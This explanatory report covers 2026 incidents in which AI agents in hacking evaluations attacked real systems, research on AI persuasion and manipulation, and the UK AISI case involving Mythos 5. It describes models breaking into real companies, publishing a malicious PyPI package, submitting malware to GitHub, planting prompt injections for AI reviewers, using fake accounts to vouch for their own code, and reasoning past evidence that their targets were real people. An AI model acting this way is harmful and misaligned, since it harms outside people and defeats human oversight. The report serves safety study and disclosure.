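In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into real systems after getting an internet connection that nobody had meant to give them. Unlike prompt injection, these incidents involved no attacker.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found six runs, making up three incidents, in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic reported these incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, which had happened in January.

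All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, each targeting a fictional organisation, built by Irregular, the testing company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't say which systems were out of bounds, and the misuse classifiers were off.

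| Model | Length | Real target | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Four runs; the most aggressive took 2,074 actions | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Copied user data and credentials, and deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One run of 1,881 actions | PyPI, the public store for software in the Python language, and then a security company | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, and entered the security company's database |
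| An internal research model | One run of 1,329 actions | A company's web application | Broke in, downloaded files and installed a script for remote control |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | One run of more than 1,500 actions | A computer belonging to an outside party | Gained administrator access, changed security settings and read one person's personal information |

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

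In three of the incidents, the model turned to the internet after progress in the exercise had stopped. Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the hidden data, then came across the real company. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets, and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised that it was attacking a real company.

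The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It determined that it could no longer finish and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to quit didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times before the run ended. OpenAI's agents had behaved similarly on tasks they couldn't solve. When an agent runs out of useful things to try in a sealed environment, it can only repeat itself or stop. An internet connection would let it search the rest of the internet.

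### From an email address to fifteen computers

Mythos 5's run shows how one online resource can lead to another. The model had decided on a supply-chain attack, which harms many users by slipping malicious code into software they rely on. It expected the fictional company to install a certain package from PyPI, so it set out to publish a malicious one there.

The model needed a PyPI account to publish anything, and it needed an email address to open the account. The email services it tried wanted a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried to get money to pay for one through online payment services and cryptocurrency, but got none. Eventually it found a free email service it could use, opened the account and uploaded the package. It had reached the internet within about 30 actions, but it didn't publish the package until about action 1,400. Ordinary sign-up checks, which websites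 use against spammers, had delayed it for most of the run.

PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sealed environments to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked its login credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database.

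If Anthropic is right about the 15 systems, no ordinary user ran the package, and the checks that protect PyPI worked fairly well. But Mythos 5 had not chosen any of these companies as a target. It entered one company's database without having known that the company existed until the package ran there. With an internet connection, a model's mistake can affect anyone who picks up what it publishes, rather than just the machines on a closed network.

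### How much the connection mattered

The first three incidents required little of the hacking skill described in the previous section. According to Anthropic, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't find or use any complex flaw. OpenAI's agents had needed a previously unknown flaw just to get out of their sandbox, whereas Claude had an open path and its targets were poorly protected.

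Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Real incidents rarely provide clearer evidence that a connection was necessary for the harm. The connection wasn't sufficient, because the models also had to carry on despite signs that their targets were real. Anthropic first attributed this to a sincere belief that everything was simulated, but has since concluded that the reasoning of the three models it studied closely was biased or reckless.

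The number of incidents is harder to interpret. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't the chance that a connected model will attack a real system, because the total includes every run in which a model might have been able to reach the internet, even if it never did. The first search also missed a set of runs, so the fourth incident wasn't found until August.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents, and no others that were as serious. This suggests such break-ins were rare, if Claude is good at recognising them in its own records.

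The victims' own defences would not have revealed the problem. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations in July, the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had enabled internet access deliberately rather than leaving it open by mistake, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains.

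### Overreach on ordinary web tasks

The four break-ins all began with an instruction to hack something, so they leave open whether a connected model would overreach on everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, contains evidence that it can. The report sorts the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
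- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, which is a kind of digital pass
- getting around limits on the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages

Several cases arose from routine research. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one in which Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. In another, Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

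The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its task was to visit randomly chosen web pages, think of something a person might do there, and do it. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information, and that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact details blank and submitted the form on 18 July.

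The police department said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

The model appears to have been making up sample text, as its task required. It did no hacking, and Anthropic found no sign that it wanted to mislead the police. Its three sentences became a false police report because it could submit the form. In a chat window, they would have been a harmless, if tasteless, example of what someone might enter.

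Anthropic had prohibited Haiku 4.5 from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms in general. Lists of forbidden actions often have such gaps because the web offers more ways to cause trouble than the people writing the lists are likely to foresee. An allowlist avoids this problem by permitting only approved actions, but it would have made this task almost impossible because the task depended on visiting random pages. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Claude models filed visa forms during tests as well as the police tip.

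Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the four break-ins. In most of them, Claude met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping, which Anthropic called persistence. Some involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations.

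The low rating seems fair for the cases with published details, which Stix and colleagues would probably class as deviation, the mildest of their three degrees. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it withheld the names of the organisations to protect them, so outsiders can't easily check the rating. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. Frequency may matter more than severity, because people give agents far more ordinary web tasks than hacking exercises, and even a small chance of overreach on each task could add up to many incidents.

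## What does knowledge of persuasion add?

An agent with internet access can write to people as well as to computers. Suppose an agent is updating a school's website and needs a password that only the school's technician has. It could explain what the password is for and let the technician decide. It could play on the technician's guilt by bringing up a mistake they made last week. Or it could claim that the head teacher had already agreed.

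*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion broadly, as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. By that definition, the agent is trying to persuade the technician in every version of the story. Explaining the reason is *rational persuasion*, which gives the technician facts to weigh. Playing on guilt is *manipulation*, which bypasses a person's ability to reason. The false claim about the head teacher is *deception*, a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

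Some writers, such as Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, use "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Most experiments measure persuasion in a broader sense, because they record whether people changed their minds and not whether the reasons were good.

An AI agent that needs access or approval depends more on what people do than on what they think. A technician, for example, can hand over a password without changing their opinion about anything. But researchers have mostly studied opinions, which they can measure safely with a survey.

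### How far can a model change someone's opinion?

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

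When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with human opponents who didn't have it. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds is wide, from 26% to 161%, and the advantage was not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

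The original article also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026 Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error, and that difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than ordinary people, but it can't establish how much the information helped.

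Newer models have beaten much stronger opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people being persuaded rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more. The models' shift of about 13 points could take someone from mild opposition, say 43, to mild support at 56.

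When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes, while the control group discussed a neutral topic with it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, belief had not rebounded significantly after two months.

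These figures come from the original article, whose data have since been corrected. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan warned readers of *Science* that the screening rules had been applied inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which cut the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044 and left the overall reduction in belief at about 20%.

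*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 US adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and researchers told a model to argue either that it was true or that it was false. The models were effective at promoting the theories as well as at arguing against them. A persuasive model can therefore leave people better or worse informed, depending on what it argues for.

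### What makes a model persuasive?

Tegmark didn't want an AI to read Kahneman's book on cognitive biases. The best evidence on whether such knowledge matters comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). They had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues, and varied one feature at a time. On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group.

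| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict what will persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3, not statistically significant |
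| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions could increase persuasiveness more than size did. When a second model chose its replies, a small open model that might run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore do little to limit access to persuasive ones.

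Personal information added little, but the wider evidence is mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective marketing, political and health messages matched to people's psychological traits. The two studies personalised messages in different ways, and knowing someone's personality may help more in selling them a phone than in changing their view of immigration.

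The number of factual claims mattered most. The models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, likewise attributes the effect that Costello and colleagues found in their work on conspiracy theories mainly to the facts in the model's replies. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with the model on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes.

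Models can produce facts much faster than people. In the contest with elite debaters, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers then coached the debaters for eight hours, using the AI that had beaten them, and restricted the AI to human speed and length. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

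The claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling a model to make things up increased its false claims without making it significantly more persuasive. People also weren't good at noticing false claims. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought the persuader had lied.

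Explicit psychological techniques did surprisingly badly in the 2025 study. Its strategies included moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Both changed opinions less than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The extra training on successful conversations, perhaps the closest the study came to giving a model a textbook on persuasion, made no detectable difference.

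All of these models had already picked up knowledge of persuasion in their ordinary training, so the experiments measure only what further teaching adds. They can't show how persuasive a model would be without that earlier knowledge. They do show that much of a model's ability to change opinions comes from broad factual knowledge and quick writing, which developers want for other reasons.

### From opinions to actions

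Getting people to act may work differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address after talking to an AI for about seven minutes. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with neutral conversations.

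The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither statistically significant. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but how much a model changes opinions is still a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

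Arguing with facts about the issue also lost its advantage in the second experiment, where it increased signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques increased it the most, by 23.7 points. The mixture included helping people plan when and how they would act, and leading them from a small commitment to a larger one. Knowledge of psychology may therefore matter more for actions than for opinions, although every strategy worked and the gap between the best and worst was only 7.5 points.

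The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't support the cause, but won signatures mainly from people who already did. The school technician is more like the second group, because their job is to help people with the website. An agent asking for the password only has to make the request look like one the technician would normally grant.

Models can also persuade people to give money. In the last of the experiments against human experts, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a professional fundraising firm. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

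Giving a signature or a few pence is a real action, but people lose little by it. Employees who reveal a password may lose their jobs, and many have been trained never to do it. We therefore can't estimate the chance of getting a password from the chance of getting a signature.

### Does manipulation work better than argument?

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation directly, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one choice. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

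The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues in the conversations about public policy, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Having a goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation. The 8.8% measures the model's propensity to manipulate, which is separate from how well manipulation works.

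On most measures, outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups that talked to the model. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

The study also measured actions, with two tests for each of the three subjects. The AI did better than the cards in two of the six tests. More people agreed to sign a petition about the policy, and more risked bonus money on their investment plan. The AI had no significant effect on donations to a policy group, requests to see a financial or health adviser, or payments for a trial of the supplement. A model that can persuade people to take one kind of action may fail to persuade them to take another, so researchers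 would have to test password requests specifically.

### Phishing and false relationships

The most closely related research is on phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that appears to come from someone trustworthy to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or revealing private information. "Spear phishing" messages are written for a particular person.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written spear-phishing messages that varied across four levels of personal detail. Participants chose to open the link in 36.9% of cases. They rated the most personalised messages 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised on a scale from 0 to 100, and the odds of opening the link rose by about 28% with each level. Personal information appears to help somewhat more in phishing than in political argument, perhaps because a message that mentions a real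 colleague or project looks like an ordinary work message.

The 36.9% comes from a study in which participants judged messages and had nothing to lose by choosing wrongly, so it doesn't estimate how many employees would click. It also isn't compared with a figure for messages written by people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written messages with real phishing emails from a database of reported attacks, but it too measured only how people perceived them. It explains that testing such messages on their intended targets would raise substantial ethical concerns, which is one reason there is little direct evidence about harmful actions.

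*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a longer experiment that came closer to measuring behaviour. Participants chatted for seven days with an AI and with a human operator, both following the same instructions for building trust, as romance scammers do. At the end, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's, and participants also trusted the AI more. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Gausen, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, counts the ability to form relationships as separate from persuasion and deception. This ability could be important for an agent that works with the same people every day, since they would come to trust it even if it had no plan to win their trust.

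Fraud takes more than persuasive writing. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested 14 models on long tasks that resembled real crimes and found that the models gave little practical help. That research was about misuse by criminals, who may already know how to write a convincing lie and need other things more, such as a bank account to receive the money.

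### Would this carry over to an agent at work?

If AI is already better at persuasion than the best people, we might expect to see the results by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to this technology, yet there is no evidence of it working outside studies. This lack of evidence isn't conclusive, because successful covert influence would be hard to spot, but it counts against the more dramatic forecasts.

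Attention is a likely explanation. Participants in these experiments were paid, and in the comparison of debaters with AI models, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. An agent trying to get a password from a technician would have less trouble getting attention, because answering requests is part of the technician's job. It also matters little if the agent's influence fades within months, because a password is useful immediately.

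However, an agent would lose some of the advantage that models have in experiments. If it were sending ordinary work emails or posing as a person, it would look odd answering every message instantly with 300 words of facts. When limited to human speed and length, the AI was only as persuasive as a well-prepared debater, though that is still very persuasive, and using the AI is far cheaper than hiring the debater.

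The agent might not need to hide that it is an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI but some people believed it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that an AI can also debunk conspiracy theories effectively when people think it is human.

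None of the break-ins in the 2026 incidents described so far depended on persuading anyone, so these incidents give little support to the idea that a model needs persuasion to do harm. Persuasion may become more useful to an agent as companies fix the technical weaknesses that made those break-ins possible.

### An illustrative calculation

An agent can send many messages at low cost, and sometimes it needs only one person to comply. Suppose it asks each of 500 employees for a login, and each has a 0.5% chance of handing it over. These numbers are invented, because no experiment has measured the real ones. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one complies is:

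P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 92%

Real employees talk to one another, so one report could stop the agent from persuading the rest. Suppose the agent writes to employees one at a time, each has a 0.5% chance of complying and a 2% chance of reporting the message, and the first report ends the attempt. The chance that someone complies before anyone reports is then about 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.02), or 20%.

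| Situation | Chance that the agent gets a login |
|---|---|
| One employee | 0.5% |
| 500 employees, nobody reports | 92% |
| One at a time, with a 2% chance of a report each time | 20% |
| The same, with an agent twice as persuasive | 33% |
| The same, with employees twice as likely to report | 11% |
| Only three people can grant the request, nobody reports | 1.5% |

A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection when an agent can reach hundreds of people and nobody reports it. A quick report helps a great deal, unless the agent writes to all 500 employees at once and gets a reply before the company can react. Even if the agent gets a login, that employee's account may not give it access to anything important.

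Even a clumsy persuader has a 92% chance of success if it can try 500 targets and none of them reports it. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise that chance only to 99%, so internet access, which lets it reach so many people, contributes more than its skill. With three targets, doubling its persuasiveness would nearly double its chance of success. Knowledge of persuasion therefore adds most when an agent has to get past a few particular people, such as the engineer who must approve its change, the auditor who reviews its work, or the maintainer of a software project. A model put pressure on one such maintainer in 2026.

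People who review an agent's requests should be harder to persuade than the participants in the experiments, because they know the subject and refusing bad requests is part of their job. But they may have approved hundreds of the agent's earlier requests without any trouble, and a tired reviewer may approve the next one without reading it. Hackenburg and colleagues list the persuasion of human auditors among the dangers of models that can out-argue experts, but their participants were strangers discussing public policy or charity. A closer test would give experienced reviewers a long run of sound requests from an agent, followed by a harmful one, and compare how often they approved the harmful request with and without a persuasive explanation.

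## What happened when a model had all three at once?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well an agent running Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The agent wrote malicious code, submitted it online to a stranger's software project, and invented people to vouch for it. This is the clearest public case of a model using coding, internet access and persuasion together.

### How AISI set up the test

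AISI was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network) with an existing one. Agents had to break into the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts in total. Each agent worked inside a sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out of it.

AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the misuse classifiers. Out-Law, a legal news service, points out that nobody had told the agents what they weren't allowed to do online.

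Some tasks also had faulty instructions. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that agents on the harder range received instructions written for the easier one. These instructions prohibited attacks on the network that AISI had meant agents to attack, which left them no permitted way to succeed. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions, the model tried to attack that network anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

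AISI did not count those attempts among the unsanctioned actions in the table below, which all took place on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs. Most of the 17 actions belonged to one agent's long effort, so they weren't 17 separate attacks. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had done something similar with their message board.

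The five other models averaged about nine runs each. If runs were independent, a model that overstepped as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of completing nine without incident. The results in the table therefore can't rule out the same rate for any single model, but the 44 clean runs together suggest that, as a group, the five behaved differently from Mythos 5 under the same conditions.

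### The attack on a stranger's project

The most serious run began with faulty instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of it. Mythos 5 first tried approaches within the rules, but they failed. It found that a machine in the range was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Its next plan was to plant malicious code in a project there and wait for the machine to download it.

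The model searched GitHub for projects that seemed to fit the exercise and mistakenly chose one whose developer had nothing to do with the test. According to SC Media, it linked the project to the exercise partly because the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records.

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub by opening a "pull request", which the project's maintainer then accepts or rejects. Mythos 5 got past GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted malicious code presented as a fix for a crash. It also emailed two developers under invented names, and some of the emails contained malicious downloads. Elsewhere on GitHub, it hid instructions for a developer's AI coding assistant to read and follow, a technique called prompt injection.

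Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the pull request and publicly warned the maintainer that it contained malware. Mythos 5 denied this, edited the code to look harmless, and claimed the malicious part was left over from private testing. Then it used a second account to pose as an ordinary user who had checked the change and found nothing wrong.

Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical report. Mythos 5 planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account, so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

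Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI. The replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion until he ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed it. The maintainer refused the change and closed the pull request. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its allotted tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. AISI's timeline of the run covers about 34.5 hours.

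The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents as they worked, so it discovered the activity through its general security monitoring. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a testing system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

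Anthropic also examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs in which the model had overstepped. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. In one, it published a fake payment page to spread malware. None of these actions is known to have compromised a real system.

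### What each ability contributed

The table below is this report's analysis of the published sequence, not AISI's or Anthropic's. Its last column is a judgement, because nobody has rerun the test with one ability removed.

| Step | Abilities it used | What would probably have remained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target on GitHub | Internet access | Without a connection, more failed attempts on the practice network |
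| Writing the malicious change | Coding | Without coding skill, messages to the developers but no malicious program of the model's own to send |
| Opening an account and submitting the change | Internet access, including permission to post | With read-only access, a malicious file on AISI's computer and the name of a project |
| Emailing developers under invented names | Persuasion and internet access | Without persuasion, a code change from an unknown account, with nobody urging the maintainer to accept it |
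| Hiding instructions for AI coding assistants | Coding and internet access | Without persuasion, this step could have gone ahead, because it didn't require a person to believe anything |
| Answering the warning and inventing a supporter | Persuasion and internet access | Without persuasion, a public warning that nobody disputed |
| Refusal by the maintainer | None; a person stopped the attack | Not applicable |

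Internet access is the only one of the three whose removal would have prevented every step that reached an outsider. This judgement also has the best support, because AISI had given the model its connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had found their own way online.

Removing coding skill would have made the attack nearly impossible, but it would also have made the test pointless, because an agent that can't write or understand programs can't attempt a hacking exercise.

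Persuasion's contribution is harder to judge. Mythos 5 had already submitted its malicious change when it began to argue, and a careless maintainer might have accepted the change without any argument. The arguments failed to persuade the maintainer, but they did make Demir begin to doubt a correct conclusion, and a less determined person might have withdrawn the warning.

A model with only average persuasive skill could have written "I reviewed the code myself" from a fake account, if it was willing to lie. Much of what looks like persuasive ability in this case may therefore be a willingness to lie, and it is not clear that removing psychology books from the training data would have changed that.

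In Mythos 5's earlier attack through PyPI, the public store for Python software, the model could publish its package without convincing a person first, and 15 real systems ran it. On GitHub, it needed a maintainer's approval and never got it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic judged the two cases about equally serious. The GitHub run went somewhat less far beyond the task, because the model had tried permitted methods first, but it was more dishonest. Anthropic had never seen this kind of social engineering against real people in an earlier incident or in its own tests.

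In AISI's GitHub run, Mythos 5 also tried to hide evidence and to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic wrote in September that Claude had not tried to do either in Anthropic's own four incidents.

### How narrow was the margin?

AISI said that its design choices and configurations had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It found no resulting harm in the real world, though some of the agents' actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. For example, one agent briefly had access to the sandbox in which a suspicious outsider was testing its code.

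The test setup only partly explains why agents attacked real targets. They had hacking tasks, an open connection and no classifiers, and Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. That is a fair criticism, and AISI has since tightened its network controls. But five models didn't attack real targets under the same conditions, and AISI reported that in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the correct instructions.

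This incident is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt. A government body disclosed it, GitHub confirmed that the activity had broken its rules, and a student and a maintainer with no stake in the test had dealt with the agent themselves. Out-Law mentions commentators who wondered whether the AI companies' incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products.

AISI also stressed that its configuration doesn't match what the public can use, which is true of most models but less clearly true of Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offers the model to invited organisations for defensive security work, and that this version lacks the safety classifiers built into its generally available counterpart, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the attack immediately, but an organisation invited to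 use Mythos 5 would have to rely on other protections.

AISI found no harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success was "narrow" in several cases. Human vigilance was the main reason the attack failed, and AISI did not think it would reliably stop a more capable agent. A GitHub safeguard also helped a little. According to Red Sky Alliance, a security information service, GitHub holds automatic checks on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them, which gave the reviewer a chance to notice the problem.

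The attack on this project nearly succeeded, but it probably wouldn't have caused a disaster. When AISI later asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its answers described a tiny hobby project with two or three downloads per release. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the likely victims would have been the maintainer and a handful of users. The change wouldn't have solved the exercise either, because the project had no connection to the target. But Mythos 5 chose the project because it seemed linked to the exercise, not because it was small, so a similar mistake could have led it to software with many more users.

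### Telling the model that its target was real

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, better information should have stopped it. AISI and Anthropic each tested the idea by replaying the run without internet access, with another AI model inventing the responses from the computer and the websites. They published their results on 23 October.

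In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the model submitted its malicious change. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary. They neutralised wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They let the agent continue 25 times for each amount of information they tried.

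Mythos 5 carried on every time, even with all 16 additions. AISI counted preparing an attack as carrying on, so not every replay ended with an attempt to deliver malicious code.

When the researchers paused the task and asked about the maintainer, about four additions were enough for Mythos 5 to say, more than half the time, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. It could draw the right conclusion from the information, but didn't act on it when it went back to work.

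A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. This suggests a clear instruction in the original task might have helped, although the seven runs in which the model attacked a forbidden network show that instructions aren't reliable either. Järviniemi and colleagues were still concerned that the model sometimes ignored the warning, and noted that developers would usually put such a rule in the agent's main instructions, not in a summary of its work.

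The researchers also examined Mythos 5's stated reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. One relied on a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In another, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

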